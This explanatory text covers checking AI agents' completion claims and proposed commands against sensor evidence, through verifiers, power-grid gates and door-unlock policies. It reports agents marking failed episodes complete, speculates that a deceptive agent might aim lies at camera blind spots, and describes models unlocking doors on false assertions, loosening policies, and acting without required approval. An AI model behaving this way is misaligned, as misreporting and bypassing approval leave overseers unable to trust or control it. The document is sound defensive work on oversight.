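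As with vehicle messages, a checker can reject the claim without determining why it is false. The camera shows a gap under the door whether the agent misread an image, skipped the image or lied. But the reason affects how far a measured detection rate can be trusted. A deceptive agent, unlike a mistaken one, might choose false claims that fall in the camera's blind spots, so a check that catches 80% of honest mistakes could catch far fewer lies.

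## Testing an AI agent's claims against sensor evidence

A program can check a vehicle safety message because the message gives a time and a place, and every value in it has a name and a unit. If an AI agent reports "I moved the pallet to bay 4", the report gives a place but no time, and it doesn't say which pallet. Somebody has to add the missing details and put the claim in a structured format before a program can compare it with a sensor reading.

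### From a sentence to a typed claim

Suppose the warehouse agent sends a robot to move a pallet and then fills in a form instead of writing a sentence. A measurement could refute each entry on the form.

| Field | Claimed value | Measurement that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Pallet 208, listed at 480 kg | The floor scale in bay 4 shows a different weight |
| Start | Bay 17 at 22:14:00 | A camera shows the pallet somewhere else at that time |
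| End | Bay 4 at 22:15:35 | A camera shows bay 4 empty at 22:16 |
| Carrier | Robot 3 | The charging station's log shows robot 3 plugged in throughout |

Warehouse robots already report in a similar way. VDA (2026), the German carmakers' association, specifies a status message for them in version 3.0 of its VDA 5050 standard. The message includes a time stamp, a position in meters, a speed in meters per second, and the load's identity and weight in kilograms. A flag shows whether the robot has determined its position, and the robot must not continue its order while the flag is false. A robot that cannot sense its load omits the load field, while an empty list means the robot is carrying nothing.

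The robot sets the status of its own actions to "FINISHED", so a correctly formatted message can be just as wrong as a sentence in ordinary language. Zhu and Cai's (2026) review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, calls a result verifiable if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. A fixed format makes it possible to look for that evidence but does not provide it.

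If the agent writes free text, another program has to extract the fields, and that program can make mistakes. For example, if it reads "bay 4" as "bay 14", the checker will reject a true report. Having the agent fill in the form avoids this step, but the form has no place for a remark like the one about the fallen domino.

### The vehicle checks in a warehouse

A warehouse checker can test the claim much as vehicle receivers test safety messages. The software in *SECREDAS* (2023), a project on secure automated driving, works through ETSI's levels of checks on each incoming message. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes a scheme that first looks up the type of message, such as an accident report, and then applies the rules for that type. The warehouse checker also needs to look up the type of claim, because claims about pallets and claims about doors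 require different sensors.

The simplest check is whether a claimed value is possible. If the warehouse has 24 bays and the robot can lift 1,000 kg, a claim about bay 31 or a load of 4,800 kg fails without any measurement. Like the limits on single fields in a vehicle message, this check catches only gross errors. If the robot put the pallet in bay 5, a claim that it used bay 4 still passes.

Distance and time give a tighter test. The route from bay 17 to bay 4 is 90 m long, and the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, so the drive takes at least 60 seconds. Lifting and lowering the pallet take another 10 seconds each, which brings the minimum to 80 seconds. The claimed 95 seconds is therefore possible, but a claim of 50 seconds would fail. Position noise, which makes the speed check hard to use on cars, hardly matters over this distance, since an error of half a meter at each end changes the trip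 length by about 1%. But the check shows only that there was enough time, so a robot that stood still for 95 seconds would also pass.

The floor scale in bay 4 can show whether something arrived. If it read 0 kg before the move and 476 kg after, the residual is 4 kg, and a threshold of 10 kg would allow for the scale's error. A reading of 310 kg would suggest the robot brought a different pallet or lost part of the load. The scale cannot distinguish two pallets of the same weight, which is a serious limitation in a warehouse full of identical goods.

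A door contact can test the route. If the only way from bay 17 to bay 4 leads through a fire door, and the contact shows that the door stayed closed from 22:10 to 22:20, the pallet cannot have made the trip. A record of the door opening is much weaker evidence, because another robot may have opened it.

A pallet still has a location when no camera can see it, so the checker can also test the claim by tracking the pallet between sightings. If a label reader finds pallet 208 in bay 17 at 22:17, the claim is false, unless someone moved the pallet back within two minutes. If no reader finds it in either bay, it must be somewhere else, and the checker can search the other bays and the robots. Vehicle plausibility checks similarly track a car from one message to the next. This check fails if someone has swapped two labels, and it is weak if hours pass between sightings.

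Finally, the checker has to look at the age of each reading. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* describes a scheme in which a message's time stamp must be earlier than the receiver's current time, but by no more than the message's validity period. A reading that confirms a completed action must also come after the action. A picture of bay 4 taken at 22:15:00 may be only a minute old when the checker uses it, but it cannot confirm a delivery at 22:15:35. An old picture would still pass both checks if a frozen camera put a new time stamp on it.

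### When the end state is not enough

Even an accurate and recent reading of the final state can support a false claim. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls a four-legged robot and checks its progress. In one test, the robot had to walk an 18.83 m circuit and return to its starting point. The software counted any position within 0.40 m of the goal as an arrival, but the robot was about 0.23 m from the goal before it took a step. A check on the end position alone would have passed a robot that never moved. The software therefore also required evidence that the robot had left, and the recorded path shows that it went as far as 6.20 m away before returning.

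Likewise, if an agent claims to have inspected every aisle and returned to its charger, its typed claim has to include each place it visited along the way and when.

In another test, the same robot inspected an office storage area after a spoken request. Each leg was 17.62 m long and the speed limit was 0.5 m/s, so walking both legs needed at least 70 seconds. The whole mission took 260 seconds, which leaves time for the eight photographs and the report. But the robot's own localization supplied the positions, so an error in it could affect both the walk and the check. Wang and colleagues say that their design does not protect against compromised sensors.

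Their software judges whether the evidence satisfies a claim, violates it, is ambiguous or is out of date, and has a separate verdict for unsafe actions. Only a satisfied claim counts as progress. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) likewise record an effect as unknown if something blocked the camera's view, instead of assuming that nothing happened. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a system that collects evidence at the end of an action, which can lead to a verdict of success or failure, or to a revised plan.

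Wang and colleagues also withhold the planning model's conclusions from the checker. If the planner's output includes a claim that the robot has grasped a cup, the checker receives the sensor data but not the claim. A confident report is therefore less likely to influence the check.

### How GAMMA checks a model's claims

*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed system of this kind and measures how much its checks help. Its simulated robot tasks depend on something the robot can no longer see, such as which of several identical containers hides a red cube after a shuffle. An existing control model, which moved the arm, completed 17.9% of the tasks on its own and 84.1% when the simulator supplied the next action and its coordinates at each stage. The GAMMA system is designed to work out those instructions from the camera images.

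It repeats four steps, once for every 16 small movements of the arm:

1. An image model called SAM-3 finds the objects in five recent camera frames and lists their coordinates.
2. A second model, the writer, looks at the frames and the list and proposes a line for the robot's memory, or nothing if nothing relevant has changed. A line might read "completed: press the first button", followed by the button's coordinates.
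3. A program, the verifier, tests each claim against the frames and the list of objects.
4. A third model, the reasoner, reads the memory without seeing any images and issues the next instruction to the arm.

The verifier handles three types of claim: that something happened, that the robot has completed a step, and that an object is at certain coordinates. It gives each claim one of four verdicts.

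| Verdict | When the verifier gives it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The evidence supports the claim | The line enters the memory, and a completed step moves the plan forward |
| Defer | The evidence for the claim has not appeared | Nothing changes, and the verifier tests the claim again in the next round |
| Correct | The coordinates do not match the evidence | The line enters the memory with coordinates that do |
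| Reject | The claim is a duplicate, or its type is one that a program handles | The verifier discards the line |

GAMMA defers a claim that a step is complete even when the images contradict it, because the claim may become true a moment later. Once GAMMA admits a claim to memory, it never deletes or rewrites the claim, so a single false one could mislead the reasoner for the rest of the task.

The Correct verdict relies on objects continuing to exist, as in the pallet example. During a shuffle, the writer records each container move on its own line, with a start and an end. If the reasoner later cites a container that doesn't fit the recorded chain of moves, the verifier substitutes the position at the end of the chain. In an early trial, recording every move instead of one final summary raised success on the hardest shuffling task from 4 of 10 episodes to 10 of 10, although later versions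 scored between 6 and 9.

### One button press, step by step

In one recorded episode, the robot had to press two buttons and then pick up the container hiding the red cube. The steps in the table are the arm's small movements.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reasoner tells the arm to press the first button |
| 128 | The writer claims that the arm has pressed it. SAM-3 still detects the button in the frames, so the verifier defers the claim and the instruction stays the same |
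| 144 | The gripper now hides the button. The verifier admits the claim, and the reasoner moves on to the second button |
| 272 | The verifier admits the claim about the second button, and the reasoner sends the arm to the container at coordinates (110, 85) |
| 624 | The episode ends in success |

The verifier treats a button as pressed if it disappears from view for several frames while the arm is on it. This evidence is indirect, because a gripper hovering just above the button would also hide it.

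The deferred claim was true. According to the simulator's record, the arm had pressed the first button by step 112, before the writer claimed it. The deferral took one round of 16 steps and prevented no error here, but it is useful in episodes where the claim comes too early. MemER, an earlier system that stores selected images instead of text, attempted the same episode without such a check. It moved on to the second button at step 64, although the arm did not press the first one until step 144, and the episode failed.

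Liu and colleagues tested the two systems in ten episodes of each of two button tasks and found that 67% of MemER's instruction changes came too early, compared with 17% of GAMMA's.

### How much each verdict contributed

The researchers then switched off one verdict at a time and ran each version 90 times on each of 16 tasks. The table shows the average success rate over all the tasks and the rates on four of them. In the two button tasks, the robot must press buttons before it picks up a container, and in the harder one the containers also change places. In the two path tasks, it must repeat a path it has seen in a demonstration.

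| Version | All 16 tasks | Buttons | Buttons with a shuffle | Path over a grid of dots | Path around sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four verdicts | 66.0% | 84.4% | 35.6% | 98.9% | 56.7% |
| Without Defer | 62.7% | 56.7% | 13.1% | 97.8% | 55.3% |
| Without Reject | 55.1% | 83.2% | 36.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Without Correct | 65.0% | 86.2% | 35.1% | 97.5% | 57.3% |
| No verifier | 51.2% | 58.2% | 14.2% | 2.1% | 6.7% |

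Without deferral, success on the simpler button task fell from 84% to 57%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the writer reports a press as complete when a press would usually be complete, not when the evidence shows that it is. They had trained the writer only on lines whose evidence was visible in the accompanying frames, but this training alone did not remove the problem. The same problem may help explain why the robot agents that Bai and colleagues tested reported most of their failed episodes as complete.

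The Correct verdict made little difference. Without it, scores fell by four to seven points on three tasks that depend on identifying the right object, but with 90 runs per task, differences of that size could be due to chance.

The overall gain of 14.8 points overstates the benefit of testing the writer's claims. About nine of those points come from the two path tasks, where the verifier discards the writer's account of the demonstration and a separate program supplies another. On a third task, where the robot must stop a moving cube, a program works out when to press the button. Average success on the other 13 tasks rose from 61.2% to 66.6%, and most of that increase came from the two button tasks.

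Liu and colleagues also replaced the writer and the reasoner, which have 9 billion parameters each, with versions about a tenth of that size. The small models averaged 57.4% with the verifier and 32.3% without it. Liu and colleagues take the larger gain of 25.1 points as a sign that checks matter more when the model is less reliable. But on three tasks, the small models also used different programs to extract the evidence. On the 13 tasks where the programs were the same, the small models gained 17.8 points. The three excluded tasks appear to be the ones that lost four to seven points without the Correct verdict, since leaving them out reproduces the published averages. On the same 13 tasks, the large models gained 17.2 points, almost as much. The verifier clearly helps both sizes, but the results are weak evidence that it helps small models more.

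### Limits of hand-written checks

All of GAMMA's results come from simulation. Liu and colleagues argue that a real robot would need a different camera system and control model but could keep the same rules for handling claims, though they have not tested this.

People also wrote every check, and each one covers a known type of event, so a rule for button presses doesn't cover a spilled liquid. Even checks on familiar actions are sometimes wrong. In tests by Bai and colleagues, checks on grasps and placements disagreed with the simulator's records in 5.5% of 524 cases.

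The two path tasks show how specialized a check can become. One depends on whether the robot circles a stick clockwise or counterclockwise. After training on 1,600 recordings, the writer still did no better than guessing, so the researchers wrote a program that reads the direction from the trail of ink in the demonstration. The program relies on details of the simulation, such as every stroke lasting exactly 50 frames. It also made at least one mistake in 7 of 30 demonstrations, and its claims have no independent check, because the same program produces both the claim and the check.

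The evidence is not fully independent either, because SAM-3 supplies the list of objects to both the writer and the verifier. If SAM-3 fails to recognize a container, the writer may leave it out, and the verifier will have no detection to reveal the omission. The writer cannot change the detections, so the verifier meets the condition of separate control for independent measurement, but the two still share a cause of error.

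A verifier that only checks claims also cannot catch an event that nobody reports. On recordings kept out of training, the writer's omissions were a bigger problem than its invented events. It produced exactly the right line for only 68% of the moments when something relevant happened, but when it wrote a line, something relevant had happened 92% of the time.

In some settings, the agent's claim may not be needed. Liu and colleagues also tried GAMMA on 26 simulated kitchen tasks with a fixed order of steps. The checks used the robot's own readings, for example that the fingers had stopped at the width of the object and the hand had then risen 3 cm. The full system completed 38.8% of the tasks, compared with 38.7% when the writer was removed and the checks alone determined when each step was complete. Similarly, if a camera and a door contact can establish that the loading door is closed,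 their signals can go directly to the alarm system without a claim from the agent. Checking claims is more useful when the agent chooses its own steps, because the right check then depends on what the agent was trying to do.

### Waiting instead of accepting or dropping

A vehicle receiver normally decides whether a message "should be accepted as valid", as Yoshizawa and colleagues put it, and drops the message if not. Dropping one message does little harm, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. Waiting can be dangerous, though, because a driver traveling at 25 m/s would reach a stopped car 50 m ahead in two seconds.

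An agent's completion report is usually less urgent than a vehicle safety message, but the agent may send it only once. Suppose the agent commands a loading door to close and reports it closed three seconds later, although the door takes 20 seconds to come down. If the checker accepts the report, the alarm arms with the door open. If it drops the report, it loses a statement that will be true 17 seconds later. If it defers its decision, the alarm stays off until the camera shows the door closed.

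Deferral works here because the door stays closed, so the evidence remains available. A button press lasts only a moment, and if the camera misses it, the evidence may never appear. GAMMA sets no limit on how long it defers a claim, so in that case the episode runs until it exceeds the maximum number of steps and counts as a failure. A warehouse would need a deadline, after which the checker calls the guard.

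Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) do set a limit in *AGM*, and they tested their system on a real robot arm. The arm had to place a cube on a target a given number of times, or put a given number of cubes into a bin, and then press a stop button. The control model alone succeeded every time when the number was one and never when it was four or five, because it could not keep count. With a counter that advanced only after a check confirmed each step, it completed all 50 trials of the first task and 41 of 50 of the second. They also found that a counter that advances after every attempt can be worse than no counter, because it counts missed grasps as progress.

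The thresholds for accepting an action as successful depend on whether the robot can undo it. If a check wrongly rejects a cube on the target, the arm only has to pick it up and place it again, so the check accepts the placement if the estimated probability of success is at least 50%. If it wrongly rejects a cube in the bin, the arm adds another cube and the count is permanently wrong, so a probability of 5% is enough. In simulation, removing this difference cut success on the bin task from 84% to 74%. After two or three rejections in a row, depending on the action, the counter advances anyway.

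That last rule would be dangerous for the loading door, because the checker would eventually accept that an open door is closed. Wrongly rejecting a report that the door is closed leads only to another command to close it, so the threshold for accepting these reports should be strict. Reports that the agent has added a dose of chemical to a tank are harder to handle, because wrongly rejecting one could lead to a double dose. Instead of rejecting a doubtful report, the checker could stop the agent from adding another dose until a person has checked.

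Another option is to ask for more evidence. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, built a system that recognizes what warehouse workers are doing from three motion sensors on their bodies. When a sensor is faulty, the system can accept its current answer, request fresh data from one sensor or hand the decision over. It chooses the option with the lowest expected cost:

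| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | r |
| Request a sensor | r − b + 0.10 |
| Hand over | 0.30 |

r is the estimated probability that the current answer is wrong, and b is how much the new data should reduce that probability. If r is 0.40 and b is 0.25, requesting the sensor data has an expected loss of 0.25 and is the best choice. If b is only 0.10, the request has an expected loss of 0.40, and handing over is better.

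In tests with simulated faults, 33.0% of the answers were wrong when the system accepted everything. When it could also request a sensor or hand the case over, 13.8% of the answers it accepted at once were wrong. It requested a sensor in only 8.9% of cases and handed over 57.5%. At that rate, a guard would have to check more than half of the agent's reports in person. A simpler rule, based only on the system's confidence and with no sensor requests, had an error rate of 14.7%, so most of the improvement came from handing over difficult cases. The system also received a quality score for each sensor, which a real warehouse would first have to produce.

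## Testing an AI agent's proposed action before it is carried out

Checking a completion report comes too late if the action has already done harm. When an AI agent controls equipment, a program can instead test each command before the equipment receives it. The program has to determine whether the action would lead to an acceptable state, which it can't do by measuring the present state alone.

Suppose the warehouse agent proposes to close the loading door. The camera shows an empty doorway, so a check of the present state would allow the command. But the door takes 20 seconds to close, and a forklift robot 15 m away is driving toward it at 1.5 m/s. The robot will reach the doorway in 10 seconds, when the door is half closed. To predict this, the checker needs the robot's position and speed, and a model of how the robot and the door move.

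A digital twin, a computer model of a physical system that software updates from measurements, can supply the prediction. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring that data also flow automatically from the model back to the equipment. Under that definition, a model that only receives measurements is a digital shadow, but it can still be used to test a proposed action.

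### A gate for power-grid commands

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate between an AI agent and the controls of a power grid. The agent has no credentials for operating equipment, so all its commands have to pass through the gate, which handles each one in four steps:

1. Check the format. The agent must submit a typed command: change a generator's output, open a line (disconnect it), cut part of the supply at one point, or do nothing. The gate rejects unknown equipment and numbers outside the allowed range.
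2. Predict the result. The gate applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates how much power each line would carry.
3. Compare the result with the limits. The grid must stay in one piece, every line must stay within its rating (the most power it can carry), and every generator must stay within its range. Cuts in supply must stay below a cap, with a separate cap for critical customers.
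4. Release or refuse. If the command breaks a limit, the gate leaves the grid unchanged and sends the list of broken limits to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f̂(x, a) is the predicted state and S is the set of states within all the limits. The gate releases the command only if G is 1.

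The prediction comes from a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that uses only linear equations. The power on a line between points i and j is b(θᵢ − θⱼ), where b describes how easily the line carries power and θ, the voltage angle, describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each point. The program finds the angles that balance the power entering and leaving every point, then uses them to calculate the power on each line.

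Suppose two lines supply a town, one carrying 60 MW and the other 40 MW, and the agent proposes to open the first. The second line would then carry all 100 MW. If its rating is 80 MW, the gate blocks the command, even though the command is correctly written and both lines are currently within their limits. If the second line were already out of service, opening the first would cut the town off from the grid, which engineers call islanding.

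The agent may have proposed the command because it misjudged the grid or because someone tampered with a work order it was following. The gate works the same way in either case because it tests only the command, not the text that led to it.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. A program, not a language model, proposed commands at random. In 500 trials that represented attacks, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe commands. A check of the format alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and the gate let none through.

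The number of unsafe commands released had to be zero, because Rafy used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. The result shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule keeps a real grid safe. The setup also determined the phrase filter's result, because Rafy decided which proposals contained the phrases.

### When the model of the grid is wrong

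A second test is more informative, because the gate's model differed from the simulated grid. In one version, the true load at each point was higher or lower than the measured load by a random amount. In the other, every line could carry less power than the gate assumed. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Largest error | Loads measured wrongly | Line ratings set too high |
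|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads do less damage because they partly cancel out. If one district uses more power than expected and another uses less, the line that supplies both may still carry about the expected amount. The errors in the ratings are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. In the town example, suppose the gate uses a rating of 110 MW for the second line, but the true rating is 20% lower, at 88 MW. The gate would release the command, and the line would have to carry 100 MW.

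The gate blocked no safe commands in either version. It could not have done so with ratings set too high, because any flow above the assumed rating is also above the lower true rating. If the ratings were set too low, the gate would block safe commands.

Wrongly set limits cause both kinds of error in vehicle checks too. For example, the width limit in VCADS may have flagged accurate reports in Tampa. A small change in an assumption can also change a limit considerably. Andrade Salazar and colleagues note that assuming a vehicle takes 3.10 seconds to reach 60 mph, instead of 2.65, would lower the acceleration limit from 10.12 to 8.65 m/s².

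A limit that is too strict is easy to notice because it causes many rejections that someone can investigate, while one that is too loose causes none. A loose limit is also more dangerous in the grid than in a car. A car can compare a false speed with the next message, but a grid command takes effect at once, and a wrong rating distorts every later decision about the same line.

Operators can add a safety margin. If the gate allowed only 80% of each assumed rating, ratings that were up to 20% too high would no longer let an overload through. But the gate would also refuse some safe commands wherever the ratings were correct. Rafy treats this choice as a matter of operating policy.

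A margin does not cover effects that the model leaves out. The DC calculation ignores voltage limits, and the gate checks one command at a time, so it may accept a series of commands that are harmful only in combination. Missing measurements also need care. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid. If a measurement is missing, the software reports an incomplete state instead of entering a zero that could make a loaded part of the grid look idle.

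Some robot systems learn their predictive model from data instead of using equations. In one comparison in *Verify2Act* (2026), the checker could not approve 38% of the plans within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. The unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved plans, so approval was almost no help in predicting whether a plan would work. With a different predictive model, the checker approved every plan that the robot carried out, and a wrong plan never caused a failure.

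Errors in a model may also become apparent once the action starts. *D-World* (2026) describes a robot system that simulates each short series of movements from the robot's measured position. The system then compares the real movements with the prediction and stops the robot if they differ too much. This works for a slow arm, but if the action opens a power switch, stopping afterward does not restore the power.

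### Unlocking a door on another agent's word

The grid gate tests what a command would do but not who may give it. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where permission matters more than the command's physical effects. An agent that controls a front door is asked to unlock it by another agent, which says that a resident is home. The network confirms which agent sent the message, but the claim may be false.

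The researchers' gate, Edge SkillGuard, never reads the assertion. It looks up the state of the house and applies seven conditions:

- The requesting agent must hold a temporary permission. Four conditions test whether a trusted central agent issued it, whether it names this requester, whether it covers this door, and whether it belongs to the current version of the system's state.
- A phone, a camera or a button must have registered the resident's presence.
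- That reading must be less than 30 seconds old.
- The house must not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

If a value is missing or has the wrong format, the gate refuses the request. For comparison, the researchers let language models decide, using six setups of four openly available models, all small enough to run on local hardware. Each setup received 120 unauthorized and 60 authorized requests under each safeguard. Half of the unauthorized requests came with a false assertion.

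| Safeguard | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 1% |
| One sentence: confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| All seven conditions in prose | 25% | 17% |
| A separate model as checker | 18% | 9% |
| Edge SkillGuard | 0% | 0% |

The setups behind the averages differed widely. With all the conditions in prose, one setup carried out 7% of the unauthorized requests and another carried out 88%. Stronger models might do better, but the errors did not come from missing information. In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlockings under the prose policy, the model had first looked up the state of the house. Models often accepted values that were close to valid ones, such as a reading one or two seconds too old.

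An assertion in the request could also lead a model to skip the lookup. Without a rule, one model looked up the state in all 60 cases when the request contained no assertion, but in only 10 of 60 when it contained one.

Zhan and colleagues also wrote policies for a garage door, a second lock, a siren and a camera. Another program then generated 682 requests that violated one of the five policies. Edge SkillGuard admitted none of them, but admitted all 150 authorized requests. As with the grid gate, this shows that Edge SkillGuard applies its policies correctly, but not that the policies contain every condition they need. The requests ended in a test inbox, so no real lock moved.

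The comparison with the language models is still useful because they had the same conditions and often failed to apply them. They were much better at writing the conditions in advance. When the researchers asked the six setups to translate the five policies from prose into the gate's format, 28 of the 30 translations passed an automatic check on the first attempt, and the other two passed after one correction. The model that had carried out 88% of the unauthorized requests translated all five policies correctly. This suggests using a language model to draft the rules and an ordinary program to apply them.

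The rules also need protection from the agents. When the researchers asked the models to loosen the door policy for convenience, every model did so. A separate check accepts automatic changes only if they make a policy stricter, and changes that loosen it need the owner's approval. The check blocked all 12 of these attempts.

### How long an approval stays valid

The gate needs the age limit on the presence reading. When Zhan and colleagues removed the conditions on the reading's source and age, the gate admitted 24 of 60 unauthorized requests, even though it still checked the requester's permission. Even with the age limit, the gate would accept a falsified reading if it were recent.

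A reading can also be recent enough during the check but out of date when the equipment moves. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They took approvals that were correct when issued and tested them again eight control steps later, which is two seconds for equipment that acts four times a second. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become wrong, depending on the system.

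The researchers estimate how long an approval will last from two numbers:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / typical recent change per step

Suppose a power line has a limit of 100 MW and carries 88 MW, and its load has recently changed by about 2 MW per step. The line has 12 MW to spare, so the approval lasts 12 / 2 = 6 steps. If the command needs 8 steps to take effect, the gate withholds it and falls back on a safe alternative. If the load changes by only 1 MW per step, the approval lasts 12 steps and the command can go ahead.

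This rule reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. It can still fail if the load jumps suddenly, because it relies on the near future resembling the recent past. It also requires a safe alternative, and doing nothing is not always safe.

A fixed age limit is simpler but may block too much. In the sensor network, a fixed limit lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1200, while the lifetime rule kept it at −960. Edge SkillGuard uses fixed limits, from 15 seconds for a lock at night to 60 seconds for switching off a siren. A fixed limit is probably better for presence, because a resident is either home or not, which leaves the lifetime rule no distance from a limit to divide.

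The checker itself adds to the delay. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the language models took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds to handle a request under the prose policy, while Edge SkillGuard took about a thousandth of a second. If a checker is slow, then either its approvals must stay valid for longer or a second, faster check must run just before the action.

### Repairing a rejected proposal

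Refusing a command may leave a problem unsolved. If a reactor is overheating and the gate rejects the agent's remedy, the reactor keeps heating up. Some systems therefore send the agent the reasons for the rejection, and the agent revises its proposal and resubmits it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, apply this to irrigation. Once a day, a language model proposes how many millimeters of water to apply, and a simulator calculates the effect on the soil:

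water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − evaporation and plant use − drainage

The language model can revise its proposal up to three times. A program then takes the final proposal as a starting point and compares it with similar amounts, with no irrigation and with filling the soil to capacity. The program chooses the amount that breaks the fewest limits and, if several tie, the one with the lowest predicted cost.

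In one example, the soil held 19.7 mm of water and would lose 3.8 mm over the next day, with no rain expected. The model first proposed 8 mm of irrigation, then 4 mm, and finally none. Without irrigation, the soil would still hold 15.9 mm, above the wilting point of 10.5 mm, at which plants can no longer draw water. All three proposals were physically possible, since the soil had room for another 52.1 mm.

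The final proposal may not have been the best one. The soil could hold 61.3 mm of water above the wilting point but had only 9.2 mm left, or 15%. A standard rule that the researchers use for comparison would probably have called for irrigation, since it does so once half of the usable water is gone. The simulation covered only one day, and not irrigating was acceptable over that period.

The researchers tested how much each part helped, using a score that combines water use, dry soil, runoff and water lost below the roots. Lower scores are better. Removing the revisions raised the score from 109.1 to 180.5. In a separate comparison on other data, removing the simulator raised it from 149.5 to 730.5, apparently because the system then watered far too little. The tests replayed recorded conditions in Michigan, Texas and Colorado, so they do not show how real crops would have grown. They also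 do not show that a language model is better than the best conventional controller.

Vyas and colleagues use the same cycle to keep industrial plants running after a fault. Language models choose a new operating state and the valve, pump or controller settings to reach it. A simulator tests these settings with the fault included, and fixed rules check the result against safety limits and a maximum recovery time. If the proposal fails, the models receive the reasons and try again. After a set number of failures, a conventional safety system takes over.

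The researchers tested two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on two simulated plants. On a set of mixing tanks, they report that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. However, the five faults they list account for only 50 runs per model, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of those. On a chemical reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30.

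When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini found safe settings in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four runs and failed whenever it needed a correction. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can fix an occasional slip but not a systematic misunderstanding of the fault. The simulator is also limited to testing remedies for faults that engineers have already modeled.

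Retrying also gives an unsafe proposal more chances to get through. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 30% of unsafe proposals, as the grid gate did with ratings 20% too high. If an agent submits three unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure may be lower because successive proposals usually resemble each other. Even so, a gate that allows retries needs a lower error rate than one that allows a single attempt.

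### Actions that are safe but pointless, unwanted or unauthorized

Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that "a physically feasible action is not necessarily a desirable action." The gate in *SAGE* (2026) blocks robot actions whose preconditions are not met, such as putting an object into a closed container, and it stopped 206 of them in tests with four models. On a separate benchmark, the gate made plans more valid but did not make them achieve the goal more often. *SafeInferCom* (2026) has a separate verdict for safe plans that do not achieve the goal, "Safe-But-Not-Goal", which falls between valid and unsafe. A checker can give that verdict only if someone has stated the goal in a form that a program can test.

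Even an action that achieves its stated goal may be unwanted. In one of the reactor tests, deposits reduced the cooling, and the agent made the reactor safe by feeding in less material, which also reduced production. That was a reasonable trade-off, but the plant's owner might have preferred to stop and clean the reactor. The warehouse agent could close the loading door without hitting anything but shut out a truck due in five minutes.

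An agent may also propose an action that is safe and useful but that it doesn't have permission to take. Rafy acknowledges that the grid gate does not judge whether an operator's objective is legitimate. Mylonas and colleagues handle permission separately, by requiring a human operator to approve certain actions. Their software followed this rule and three others in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. When they removed the software layer that enforces the rules, one of the models carried out the restricted action without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

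The restricted actions in that test only started simulations and forecasts, so a mistake could not have disconnected anyone. Each approval covers one action with fixed settings, and by default the operator has five minutes to give it. A grid can change considerably in that time, so if the system controlled real switches, it would need to repeat the physical check after the operator approved the command.

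## From failed checks to action against the sender

A receiver that rejects a message also has to decide what to do about the sender. Dropping one message does little harm, but shutting a car out of the network discards all its later warnings, so exclusion needs much stronger evidence.

### Why one failed check proves little

Suppose one message in 1,000 is false, and a check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are false, and the check rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 1,998 of the 99,900 correct ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are right. A receiver with 100 neighbors, each sending ten messages a second, would raise about 20 false alarms and one correct alarm every second.

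The receiver can instead wait until a sender fails 5 of 10 messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest sender does so is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 10

which is about 7 in ten million. A car that sends only false messages would reach five failures more than 99.9% of the time. If one car in 1,000 is like this, more than 99.9% of the accusations are right.

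Even then, receivers using the rule would miss some attackers and accuse some honest cars. An attacker who falsifies only three messages in ten would reach five failures less than 1% of the time. A receiver that judges 100 honest neighbors once a second would wrongly accuse one of them about every four hours. A million cars in such traffic would make more than 70 wrong accusations a second.

Repeating the check removes only errors that change from message to message. Suppose 2% of honest cars have a miscalibrated sensor and fail the check every time, while the others never fail. The check still rejects 2% of honest cars' messages, but the rule now accuses 2% of honest cars, about 27,000 times as many as before. Only about 5% of accusations would be against attackers, and waiting for 50 failures in 100 messages would not help. The Tampa and Wyoming recordings contain recurring failures like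 these. Receivers should perhaps ignore a car with a bad sensor, but its driver is not an attacker.

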